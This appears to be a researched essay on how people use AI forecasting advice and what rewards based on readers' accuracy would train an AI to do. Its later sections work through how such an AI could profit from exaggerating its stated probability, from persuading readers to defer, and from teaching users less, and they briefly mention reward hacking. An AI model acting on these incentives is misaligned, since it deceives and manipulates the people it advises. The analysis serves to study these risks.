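Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people respond when a chatbot is confidently wrong. They used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short rationale.

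In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, although they consulted it only about half the time. When they consulted it, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Access also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

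Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The fall in accuracy shows that the chatbot misled people, but not how closely they scrutinised its answers. Some of those who followed a wrong answer would have given the same tempting answer alone. Others may have read the rationale and found it convincing. Comparing these participants with a group that saw the chatbot's answers without rationales would show whether the rationales made people easier or harder to mislead.

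In another experiment with 450 people, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the share of its wrong answers that they rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2%, up from 87.6%), so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. This may be partly because they were working harder on the puzzles themselves, since their accuracy without the chatbot rose from 42.4% to 64.2%.

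Shaw and Nave always combined the payments with the feedback, so their results can't show which of the two mattered. This gap is important for forecasting because an employer can pay people for accurate forecasts, but nobody can tell them immediately whether a bill will pass in December.

### Can people check a forecast's reasons?

A defender of explanations could reply that most of these experiments used explanations nobody could check easily. On this view, reasons help only when checking them takes less effort than answering the question without them. A reader can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two without being able to solve it, but the only way to check the highlighted words in a beer review is to read the review. This view would also explain why sources worked better than explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

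Shaw and Nave's results pose a problem for this reply. The tempting answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, that the ball costs 10 cents, takes a few seconds to check. The bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, not the $1.10 stated in the puzzle. People who consulted the chatbot still accepted most of its wrong answers to puzzles of this kind. Answers may need to be easy to check, but people must also bother to check them.

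Of the 308 participants in Kim and colleagues' study, 189 never opened a source. On questions where participants did open one, they spent 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. When the AI was wrong, they got the right answer 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they had not, though those who chose to open sources may have been more careful anyway. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so even people who opened them often kept the wrong answer.

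Forecasting meets the condition only in part. A reader can check some of the reasons, but nobody can check the forecast until the outcome is known. If the AI linked to the parliamentary records, Paul could confirm the 70% base rate in a few minutes, much faster than finding and counting the bills himself. He could use a news search to check whether the bill's sponsor is still in office. A claim that the party leadership privately wants the bill to fail is much harder to check.

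*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* found causal reasoning in 77% of forecasters' rationales and statistical reasoning in only 19%. An AI instructed to start from base rates, like Schoenegger and colleagues' well-prompted assistant, might give more reasons that readers can look up.

Even when every fact is correct, the reader must still decide how much weight to give each one. The same facts about the housing bill could support a forecast of 60% or 75%. Checking facts is therefore better for catching a gross error than for improving a forecast that is already reasonable. A single false statement, such as the name of the wrong bill, can be enough to reject the advice. Confirming ten true statements takes longer and doesn't help the reader weigh them.

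The condition is easiest to meet when the forecast extends a published series and hardest to meet for one-off political events. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, a link to Bitcoin's current hash rate, with its units, would have let anyone who mistook the hash rate for a price correct the error. But if an AI says that a minister will probably resign because she has lost the confidence of her colleagues, a reader who doesn't know the party can check almost none of this and has little to rely on except trust in the AI.

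## Do people forecast better after the AI is taken away?

A person who understood an AI's reasons should keep some of the benefit when the AI is gone. The most direct test of understanding is therefore to let people forecast with an AI, take it away, and give them new questions. If they only copied the AI, they should do no better on these questions than people who never had one.

### Choosing the new questions

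The result depends on how closely the new questions resemble the old ones. Asking Ruth about the housing bill again would mostly test her memory, since she may recall that the AI said 70%. She might also do well on a transport bill at the same stage just by reusing that number. To detect this, a researcher could ask about a bill at an earlier stage, where perhaps only 30% of past bills became law. Someone who understands why the stage matters will lower their forecast rather than repeat 70%, which would be too high.

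The new questions can also be too different from the old ones to test whether someone understood the advice. Nadia followed the argument about the housing bill closely, but she can't use it to forecast next year's inflation. If she forecasts inflation badly, she has not gained a general forecasting skill, but she may still have understood the bill.

People's scores after the AI is taken away also depend on how hard they try. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved performance at first, but afterwards people did worse without it and gave up more often. Liu suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. If someone gives up quickly, her score may understate how much she understands.

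### An hour of training

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of lasting improvement in people who were taught to reason. It covers four forecasting tournaments, sponsored by IARPA, that a research team called the Good Judgment Project entered from 2011 to 2015. The team randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or none. The training took less than an hour and covered base rates, how far to revise a forecast on new evidence, the value of averaging independent estimates, and common biases. Participants then spent about nine months forecasting events such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

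| Tournament | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 119 and 113 (two courses) | 152 | 10% and 11% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

The researchers' own summary gives the range as 6 to 11%. Trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each year, so the effect lasted for months and carried over to questions the training had not mentioned.

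Some of the gain may have come from extra effort. In the first year, trained forecasters made more forecasts per question, and people who updated more often in this way were more accurate. The results also cover only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, and most participants had done some graduate study. A typical chatbot user might therefore gain less from the same hour of training.

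In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which lessons they had used. Their forecasts were more accurate when they said they had compared the event with similar past events, as Paul learned to do with the housing bill. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that such comparisons would be the part of an AI's explanation most worth remembering.

An improvement of about 10% is small compared with the improvement a person can get by copying the AI. In the earlier example, a person who scores 0.16 lowers her score by 44% if she copies an AI that scores 0.09, while a 10% improvement lowers it only to 0.144. An experiment could easily detect the benefit of having the AI but miss a lasting gain of this size. Based on the spread of scores in the first tournament, a researcher would need about 75 people per group, each answering dozens of questions, for an 80% chance of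 detecting the effect. For the smaller effect in the third tournament, the researcher would need about 185 per group.

### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used data from the same tournaments to study how the training worked. In their model, a forecaster can improve by reducing bias (a tendency to go too high or too low), using more information, or reducing noise (variation in her forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome).

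They illustrate these with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The Brier scores in this table follow from their example.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 0.1875 |
| Also learns the first toss (information) | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.125 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one (noise) | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.25 |
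| Thinks heads has a 60% chance (bias) | Always 36% | 0.20 |

The second and third forecasters give the same mixture of 50% and 0%. Their scores differ because only the second forecaster's numbers vary with the outcome.

For real events, the model imagines a total of all the evidence for and against, Z\*, scaled to have a variance of 1. The event happens if the total is positive. The forecaster has her own estimate of the total, Z, which she converts into a probability. Then

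- bias = average of Z − average of Z\*
- information = covariance of Z and Z\*
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

Covariance measures how closely two quantities move together. Information ranges from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. Nobody can observe Z or Z\* directly, so the researchers estimate the three components from forecasts and outcomes across many questions.

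They compared trained and untrained individuals on 191 questions, using forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled.

| Component | Untrained | Trained | Share of the untrained group's Brier score removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.8% |
| Information | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.0% |
| Noise | 0.91 | 0.70 | 6.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from less noise, which was unexpected because the designers had meant the training to reduce biases. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the training helped people turn vague hunches such as "very likely" into consistent numbers, and that starting from base rates made their forecasts steadier. Noise also left the most room for improvement, since eliminating it would have halved the untrained group's score.

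The model's "noise" includes overconfidence, although a person who always exaggerates is making a systematic mistake. Teaching her to exaggerate less improves her reasoning, but it would appear in the results as a reduction in noise.

### Copying also reduces noise

Mixing forecasts reduces noise without any reasoning, so a fall in noise when people use an AI doesn't show that the AI has taught them to reason more carefully, as the training did. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) found that taking a simple average of many people's probabilities improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained individuals, the fall in noise improved the Brier score by 0.07, but averaging also increased bias and lost some information, so the net improvement was about 0.05.

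In the model, a little copying is enough to match the training's reduction in noise. Suppose an AI has the same information as an untrained forecaster and is just as noisy, but its noise is unrelated to hers. If she gives its estimate a weight of w, her noise falls to (1 − w)² + w² of its original level, so a weight of 0.5 halves it. The training reduced noise by 23%, and a weight of about 0.13 would do the same.

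A higher information score does not prove better understanding either. Trained forecasters who worked in teams had an information score of 0.45, compared with 0.31 for those who worked alone. Team members could argue with one another, but they could also see one another's predictions, and copying a well-informed teammate's prediction can raise a forecaster's score even if they don't understand the reasons for it.

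Removing the AI solves part of this problem, because people can't mix their forecasts with a number they can no longer see. But a number they remember can still reduce noise. Someone who answers 70% for every bill, for example, has no noise but also no information. The trained forecasters' information did not fall, so they had not settled on a stock answer. Researchers should therefore test whether noise falls without a loss of information, using questions that a single remembered number could not answer.

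### Practising with an AI

Researchers have run tests of this kind in other subjects, usually by comparing people who practised with AI and people who practised without. In autumn 2023, Bastani and colleagues ran one of the largest, described in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. They gave nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. The experiment covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

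In each session, students first solved practice problems and later worked without AI. During practice, everyone had the textbook and course notes. One group also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and another had GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. Once the AI was gone, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss, but its users' practice gains did not lead to comparable gains when they worked alone. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". GPT Tutor combined teachers' input with a refusal to give answers, so the comparison cannot show which of these protected the students.

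People can also learn from AI-written help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to solve mathematics problems with hints by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, but its gains did not differ significantly from the tutor group's.

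In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar Python library and gave half of them an AI assistant, according to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*. Everyone took a quiz minutes later. Anthropic, the AI company where both researchers work, reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the task in about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

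The groups differed most on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. Forecasters need a similar skill to notice that an AI has described the wrong housing bill. If AI help weakens this ability in forecasters too, they will become worse at checking the advice they depend on. But the study was small, and the engineers took the quiz minutes after first using the library, so the results don't show what they would know after months of use.

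### Explanations without answers

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, separated an AI's answer from its explanation. Participants chose which of two meals had more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each nutritional fact, such as that avocados are high in fat, was relevant to three questions. Participants answered one before getting any help, one with help, and one afterwards without it.

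Three experiments, with 221 to 268 people each, tested different kinds of AI help. In each, participants also answered some questions without AI and learned only whether they were right. The table shows people's improvement as a fraction of the improvement possible, so going from 60% correct to 80% counts as 0.5.

| AI help | Gain with the AI | Later gain without it | Later gain after no AI help |
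|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Own answer first, then the AI's answer and explanation | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of help improved people's immediate choices, but only an explanation with no answer helped them learn significantly more than they did without AI. A replication with new participants confirmed this. People who saw only the explanation had to work out for themselves that the meal with avocado probably contained more fat.

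The middle row matters most for research on advice because people answered before they saw the AI's advice, as in a judge-advisor experiment. They improved their answers after seeing the advice, but learned no more than they would have without it. The explanations were good enough to learn from, since participants who got the same explanations as feedback, together with whether they had been right, had a later gain of between 0.320 and 0.354 in all three experiments. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may study feedback on their own answers more carefully than an AI's suggestions.

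Explanations without answers produced a later gain of 0.388 among participants who enjoy effortful thinking, compared with 0.255 among the rest. The AI was always right, so the study couldn't show whether participants would have noticed a false explanation. The later test came within minutes and asked about the same facts. Remembering that avocados are fatty is more like Paul remembering a base rate than becoming a better forecaster in general.

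### Experts who get used to help

The students, engineers and quiz-takers were all learning something new. People who already have a skill might lose it if an AI does part of the work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Budzyń and colleagues studied this in colonoscopies at four centres in Poland, where 19 experienced doctors had begun using an AI that helps detect adenomas, growths that can become cancerous.

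In the three months before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after they started, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The AI was not assigned at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling for another reason.

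For beginners, some evidence points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with an AI that points to growths on the screen later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors. If the result holds up, one explanation might be that pointing to a growth shows the trainee what to look for, which a bare probability cannot do.

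### How much of this applies to forecasting?

No published experiment appears to have given people an AI for forecasting, taken it away and tested them on new questions. The experiments on AI-assisted forecasters measured accuracy only while people had the AI. Any answer therefore has to rely on evidence from other tasks, which differ from forecasting in ways that could make the effects larger or smaller.

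Forecasters who spend a year copying an AI's forecasts may lose less than the students in the Turkish school who let the chatbot do their work. Students who practised alone learned from it, and those who relied on the chatbot missed that learning. Forecasters seem to learn less from experience, probably because their feedback is slow and uncertain. Chang and colleagues found that people who had taken part in an earlier tournament were not significantly more accurate than newcomers.

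Giving up early could do more harm in forecasting than in a quiz, because good forecasters look for evidence and keep revising. If people who are used to an AI stop after their first guess, their forecasts will be worse even if they remember everything the AI told them.

The results on learning from explanations seem more likely to carry over, because they depend on how people treat an answer they have already been given. Most chatbots give a forecast and its reasons together, and Gajos and Mamykina's participants learned nothing when advice was presented that way. An assistant that supplied base rates and withheld its own forecast would be closer to the version that participants did learn from. People might learn a base rate for bills from it, and with enough examples they might learn to look for base rates elsewhere.

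An ordinary person who uses a chatbot in the usual way will most likely show little or no improvement on unrelated questions once the chatbot is gone. She might become worse than before, but that is much less certain because she may have had little forecasting skill to lose. Superforecasters have more to lose, and the Polish study suggests that even experienced people may get worse after working with an AI, but looking for adenomas is very different from forecasting.

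## What does a reward for the person's accuracy favour?

The experiments described so far studied what people did with an AI's advice. A developer can also use people's forecasts to train the AI that gives the advice. The AI writes a message, and a reader gives a probability after reading it. Once the outcome is known, the reader's forecast is scored for accuracy, and the AI receives that score as its reward. Training then makes the AI more likely to write the kinds of message that earned high rewards.

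Rewarding the AI for the reader's accuracy seems sensible, because the advice is meant to make people more accurate. But the reward depends only on the reader's final forecast and the outcome, so whether it favours deference or understanding depends on what readers already know and how they respond to numbers and reasons.

### A model trained on its readers' forecasts

Band and colleagues built a system that graded a language model's paragraphs by the forecasts readers made from them. They were worried that language models state false claims with complete confidence and that readers then make confident mistakes, so they wanted the paragraphs to state the model's own uncertainty accurately.

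Llama 2 7B, a small language model, went through two training steps. In the first, the original model wrote eight paragraphs in response to each request, and Claude 2, a larger model, merged them into one paragraph whose confidence statements reflected how often each claim had appeared. Llama then learned to write such summaries directly. In the second step, it wrote a paragraph about the subject of a trivia question, and a reader assigned a probability to each possible answer. The reward was the natural logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer, so it was −0.36 for a probability of 70% and −2.30 for 10%. This logarithmic score is strictly proper, like the Brier score.

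The training used language models as readers instead of people. Claude 2 acted as the reader for a sample of paragraphs, and Band and colleagues trained two smaller models to imitate it. One listed the answers it found in a paragraph and the other gave each a probability. When a paragraph states percentages, this simulated reader needs to do little more than copy them. Asked about the classic book in which a boy hides in a barrel of apples, the model trained with this reader gave *Treasure Island* (the correct answer) a 75% chance and *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%.

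The table gives results on new trivia questions. Calibration error is the average gap between readers' confidence in their top answer and how often that answer was correct.

| Training | Accuracy, AI reader | Calibration error, AI reader | Accuracy, human readers | Calibration error, human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct answers | 63.3% | 0.367 | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Confidence summaries only | 61.0% | 0.166 | 57.4% | 0.163 |
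| Summaries, then the reader's score | 64.7% | 0.108 | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The first row makes the reward look better than it is, because that model wrote no confidence statements. Its readers treated every answer as certain, so its calibration error equals its error rate. In the fairer comparison, between the second and third rows, rewarding the model with its reader's score reduced calibration error by about a third. The benefit carried over to science exam questions, where calibration error fell from 0.313 to 0.213.

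Band and colleagues told both AI and human readers to ignore what they already knew about the answers, because they were interested in people who rely strongly on the model. They also asked the human readers to take the paragraphs literally. They chose 15 human readers from 117 candidates, then dropped five whose answers no longer agreed well with Claude's. These choices make sense for testing whether a text conveys a probability clearly, but they also build deference into the training and the evaluation. A reader who follows the instructions has no forecast of her own, so her weight of advice is effectively 1.

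### Later work

With a weight of 1, the reader's forecast is the model's own probability, so a developer could leave the reader out and score the model directly. Much of the later work does this. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a model on the Brier scores of its own forecasts, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses proper scoring rules to train models to state how confident they are in their answers. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that maximising such a score means minimising the sum of an information gap, which comes from failing to find relevant information, and a reporting gap, which comes from failing to turn that information into an accurate probability. Advice adds a third gap, between the model's probability and the reader's final one.

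Two other projects also judge a text by how well a reader does with it. In *Text Reinforcement for Multimodal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), the reader is a forecasting model that uses a text to help predict a series of numbers, and the model that writes the text gets a higher reward when the predictions have a smaller squared error. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) measures how much people learn from science news, using five types of simulated reader based on human participants. The simulated readers answer questions before reading an article, then read it, write a short note of what they remember, and answer again from the note alone. This is closer to a test of learning than Band and colleagues' procedure, in which the reader can see the paragraph while answering.

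No published system appears to train an AI on forecasts of future events made by people who have their own views. The reward itself is therefore the main basis for predicting what such a system would learn.

### Different routes, same reward

Ruth, Paul and Nadia all ended at 55% on the housing bill. If the bill passes, the AI gets a Brier reward of −0.2025 for each of them. It gets the same reward for teaching Paul the base rate as for giving Ruth a number from a source she trusts. The rewards would also be equal under any other scoring rule, because the score depends only on the final forecast and the outcome.

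When two messages receive the same reward, training does not push the model towards either, so it may keep writing explanations if it already does. Band and colleagues also penalised their model for moving too far from the text it wrote before the second step. Explanations could survive for these reasons alone, but if a shorter or more flattering message improved readers' forecasts slightly more, the reward would favour that message.

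The designers of *Text Reinforcement for Multimodal Time Series Forecasting* did not rely on accuracy alone to keep their texts readable. They added a second reward, which checks for keywords from the relevant field, so that people could still interpret the texts. (A text can contain all the right words and explain nothing, so this is a weak safeguard.)

### Why more weight is better

Suppose the AI's own probability is p and it reports this honestly. The reader's unaided forecast is h and her weight of advice is w, so her final forecast is h + w(p − h). If p is the true chance of the event, her expected Brier score is p(1 − p) plus the squared distance between her final forecast and p. That distance is (1 − w) times the original disagreement, so

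expected score = p(1 − p) + (1 − w)²(p − h)².

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows everything the AI knows. The second is the cost of the reader's remaining disagreement with the AI. For the housing bill, with h at 40% and p at 70%, the result is:

| Weight of advice | Final forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.300 |
| 0.39 | 51.7% | 0.243 |
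| 0.5 | 55% | 0.233 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.214 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.210 |

The score keeps improving as the reader gives the AI's forecast more weight, up to a weight of 1, where she copies it. By the AI's own estimate, anything that makes her trust it more is therefore worth doing until she reaches that point. Most of the benefit comes from persuading sceptics, since raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 improves the score by 0.0675 and raising it from 0.5 to 1 improves it by only 0.0225.

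The calculation assumes p is correct, so it would give an overconfident AI the same answer, and the same expected benefit from being believed, as a well-calibrated one.

The conclusion does not depend on the Brier score. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, explains that proper scoring rules can be described by a Bregman divergence, a measure of the difference between two predictions p and q built from a curve F that bends upward:

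F(p) − F(q) − F′(q)(p − q).

If F(x) is x², this is (p − q)², the penalty in the Brier score. Other choices of F give other scoring rules, including the logarithmic rule. Under all of them, the expected penalty shrinks as the reader's forecast moves toward p.

### Saying 100% to produce 70%

So far the AI has reported its probability honestly, but the reward does not require this. If it states some other number a, the reader's final forecast is h + w(a − h). The AI expects the best reward when this equals p, so its best message is

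a = h + (p − h)/w.

For the housing bill, with a weight of 0.5, this is 40% + 30%/0.5 = 100%. The AI tells the reader that the bill is certain to pass, and she moves halfway, to exactly 70%. Her expected score is 0.21, compared with 0.2325 if the AI had been honest.

The scoring rule is still proper, but it scores the reader's forecast, so it rewards her honesty rather than the AI's. The AI is rewarded when her forecast is accurate, even if its own statement is false.

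Liu and Sinchaisri derive a more general version of this result in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. In their model, an advisor wants a person's final estimate to be as close as possible to a target, T. The person combines her own estimate, h, with the advisor's recommendation, a, according to how precise she thinks each is. If she thinks the advisor is k times as precise as her own view, she settles on (h + ka)/(1 + k). She may also consult a personal AI, which recommends s. Their Proposition 1 gives the advisor's best recommendation as

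a = T + (T − h)/k + Δ(T − s).

The second term offsets the influence of her own view, and the third offsets the influence of the other AI. Δ grows with the chance that she consults the other AI and is zero if she never does. In that case, her weight on the advisor is k/(1 + k), and substituting this into the equation gives the simpler formula above, with p as the target.

Suppose a reader starts at 40% on a transport bill, the AI's own probability is 50%, another chatbot says 45%, and she gives equal weight to every view she hears, including her own. If she never asks the other chatbot, the AI does best by saying 60%. If she always asks it, the AI should say 65%, and if she asks it half of the time, about 62%. Liu and Sinchaisri find that when an advisor is unsure whether the person will consult another source, the adjustment is largest at an intermediate level of trust in the other source,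 because an advisor can do little to offset a source that dominates the decision.

### When does exaggeration pay?

The model assumes that the reader takes the advisor's number at face value. A reader who notices that only 70% of the events an AI calls certain happen can correct for the overconfidence or stop trusting the AI. But she first needs to see many outcomes, which can take months when the questions are about legislation.

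Exaggeration also depends on how consistently people discount advice. If readers start from the same forecast but differ in their weights, and the AI cannot tell them apart, its best message becomes

a = h + (p − h) × (average of w) / (average of w²).

Soll and Larrick's two people both have an average weight of 0.3, but the best message differs between them. If the person always moves three-tenths of the way to the advice, the formula gives 140%, so the AI would say 100%, and the person's forecast would still fall short of 70%. If she copies the advice 30% of the time and otherwise ignores it, the average of w and the average of w² are both 0.3, and the best message is the honest 70%. Exaggerating wouldn't help, because it has no effect when she ignores the advice and she copies the exaggeration when she doesn't. If half of the readers copy the advice and the other half move halfway to it,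 the best message is 76%.

Since compromise is more common than outright copying, some exaggeration would probably pay with typical readers.

An AI that writes one message for many people also has to consider their starting forecasts. If they all have the same weight, the formula applies to the average of those forecasts. When that average equals p, honesty is best, because an exaggeration that helps people whose forecasts are too low hurts those whose forecasts are too high. A chatbot can exaggerate more effectively because it talks to one person at a time, and that person may have told it her forecast and asked for criticism.

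In Band and colleagues' system, readers give the model's message a weight of 1, so the best message is p. The instruction that makes readers defer therefore also removes the incentive to exaggerate. That incentive would return if developers trained the same model on people who discount what it writes.

### Paying for improvement

A developer might prefer to reward the AI for how much it improves the reader's forecast, rather than for how accurate her final forecast is. The reward would then be the Brier score of her unaided forecast minus that of her final forecast. This doesn't change which message is best on any single question, because she makes her unaided forecast before the AI writes, so the AI can affect only her final score.

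With repeated use, however, today's message can affect next month's unaided forecast. Suppose the reader learns about base rates from the AI and starts at 60% on a similar bill instead of 40%. The AI's probability is again 70% and her weight is still 0.5.

| Reader's unaided forecast | Expected final score | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2325 | 0.0675 |
| 60% | 0.2125 | 0.0075 |

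She is more accurate than before, but an AI rewarded for how much it improves her forecast loses almost 90% of its reward. An AI rewarded for her final accuracy gains a little, though it would gain nothing if she copied it completely, since her final forecast would be 70% wherever she started. Real learning would usually be slower. If a person with a Brier score of 0.16 copies an AI that scores 0.09, the improvement is 0.07. Reducing the person's unaided score by 10%, about what the Good Judgment Project's hour of training achieved, would cut the reward for improvement by nearly a quarter.

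This matters only if training or selection takes the later questions into account. *KnowledgeGain* scores an article by comparing simulated readers' accuracy before and after they read it. If an AI were rewarded for this gain separately on each article, with new readers each time, it would lose nothing by teaching them well. An incentive to teach less appears when the same people return and someone adds up their improvement over months. Even if the AI plans nothing, a company that tests several assistants and keeps the one with the largest total improvement could end up choosing the one that taught its users least.

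### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

The AI's reward depends on real outcomes, not on its own estimate of them, which weakens the case for unlimited influence. If the reader knows something useful that the AI does not, moving her all the way to p makes her less accurate, and over many questions this will lower the AI's reward.

This gives only limited protection. In the earlier example, where a person scores 0.16, an AI scores 0.09 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best fixed weight on the AI was 0.77. A reward based on outcomes would push readers up to that weight and penalise any message that pushed them further. But 0.77 is higher than most of the average weights researchers have measured, so the reward would still push nearly everyone to give the AI more weight. The penalty for going too far is also small, since copying the AI outright scores 0.090 and the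 best weight scores 0.083. If the correlation is 0.75 or more, the reward favours more weight until the person copies the AI completely.

An AI can earn more than this if its message helps the reader apply her own knowledge. Take 100 bills like the housing bill. In 80 of them the sponsor is still in office, and 80% of those pass. In the other 20 the sponsor has resigned, and 30% pass. The reader knows from the news whether the sponsor has resigned, but the AI does not. Its forecast of 70% is correct on average, and a reader who copies it expects a score of 0.21. If the AI instead writes that the chance is 80% with the sponsor in office and 30% without, she can choose the right figure, and her expected score falls to 0.17.

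Here the reward favours getting the reader's information into the forecast, whether she or the AI does the combining. The conditional message does this and also gives her something close to a reason, since she learns which fact matters and by how much, and could use that again on another bill. But the AI could get the same 0.17 by asking her whether the sponsor has resigned and then giving her the appropriate number to copy. The conditional message has an advantage only when the AI can't ask, for example because it is writing a report for many readers or because the news will arrive after the conversation ends.

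None of this could happen with Band and colleagues' readers, who ignore what they know and so can't use it to correct the AI. That version of the reward therefore never penalises the AI for influencing them too much.

### Are reasons the best way to win over sceptics?

A second argument for the reward is that people discount bare numbers, so an AI rewarded for their accuracy would have to give them reasons. This is partly right, because the AI cannot exaggerate beyond 100%. Exaggeration alone can therefore bring the reader to p only if the weight she gives the advice is at least (p − h)/(1 − h), which is 0.5 for the housing bill. (When p is below h, the minimum of 0% sets a similar limit.) At a weight of 0.39, the average in older advice-taking studies, even a claim of certainty brings her only to 63%. To bring her closer to p, the AI has to make her give its advice more weight.

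Good reasons can do this, but so may confident wording, which costs nothing to add, or an explanation that nobody examines.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment measured how often people followed an AI's right and wrong answers when given explanations or sources. If those rates stayed the same however accurate the AI was, a rough calculation suggests that sources alone would produce more correct answers than an explanation alone when the AI was right less than about 75% of the time. Above that, the explanation would do better, because getting people to accept the AI's answers would matter more than catching its rare mistakes. A reward for the person's accuracy would therefore increasingly favour persuasion over checking as the AI became more accurate.

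The same calculation also gives some support to the optimistic view. An explanation with sources would beat one without them however accurate the AI was, and would beat sources alone once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Training an AI on such readers would therefore favour including both. This depends on readers being able to check the answer, so adding sources to a forecast about a minister's resignation would raise the reward less.

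### Rules with the same ideal can train different forecasters

These arguments concern the message that would earn the highest reward. Training may not find that message, because a model learns from a limited number of attempts and the scoring rule affects what it learns from each. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested this effect on a model's own forecasts, with no reader involved.

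They trained copies of the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions about news events, using a different strictly proper scoring rule as the reward each time. For each question the model wrote eight answers, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. They then tested the models on 965 new questions. The table shows how much of each improvement came from better use of information and how much from less noise, using Satopää and colleagues' model. Negative figures mean that noise became worse. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models produce.)

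| Scoring rule used as reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average answer length (tokens) | Gain from information | Gain from less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 454 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 1,089 | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 363 | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8), stresses low probabilities | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 790 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
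| Beta(8,8), stresses probabilities near 50% | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 2,692 | 3.7% | −1.6% |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 663 | | |

Every rule rewards a forecaster most for stating what it believes, but the models trained with them differ. The logarithmic and Brier models have almost the same Brier score, but the logarithmic model improved more by reducing noise and the Brier model more by using information. The longest answers were about seven times as long as the shortest, although the reward depended only on the final probability.

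The rules differ in how heavily they weight particular mistakes. If an event happens, raising the forecast from 10% to 20% improves the logarithmic score 3.8 times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. Under the Brier score, the ratio is only 1.9. A model trained on the logarithmic score therefore gets a relatively stronger signal from its confident mistakes.

Most results in the table come from one training run per rule, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. When Turtel and colleagues trained three models with each of the two main rules, the logarithmic models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 versus 0.1662), reversing the order in the table. The models still improved in different ways, with more information in the Brier models and less noise in the logarithmic ones. Turtel and colleagues did not repeat the training runs for the other three rules, and they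 used the same training settings for every rule, which may have suited some better than others.

Band and colleagues noticed something similar on a smaller scale. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't, in theory, change which text is best, but they found that it reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended.

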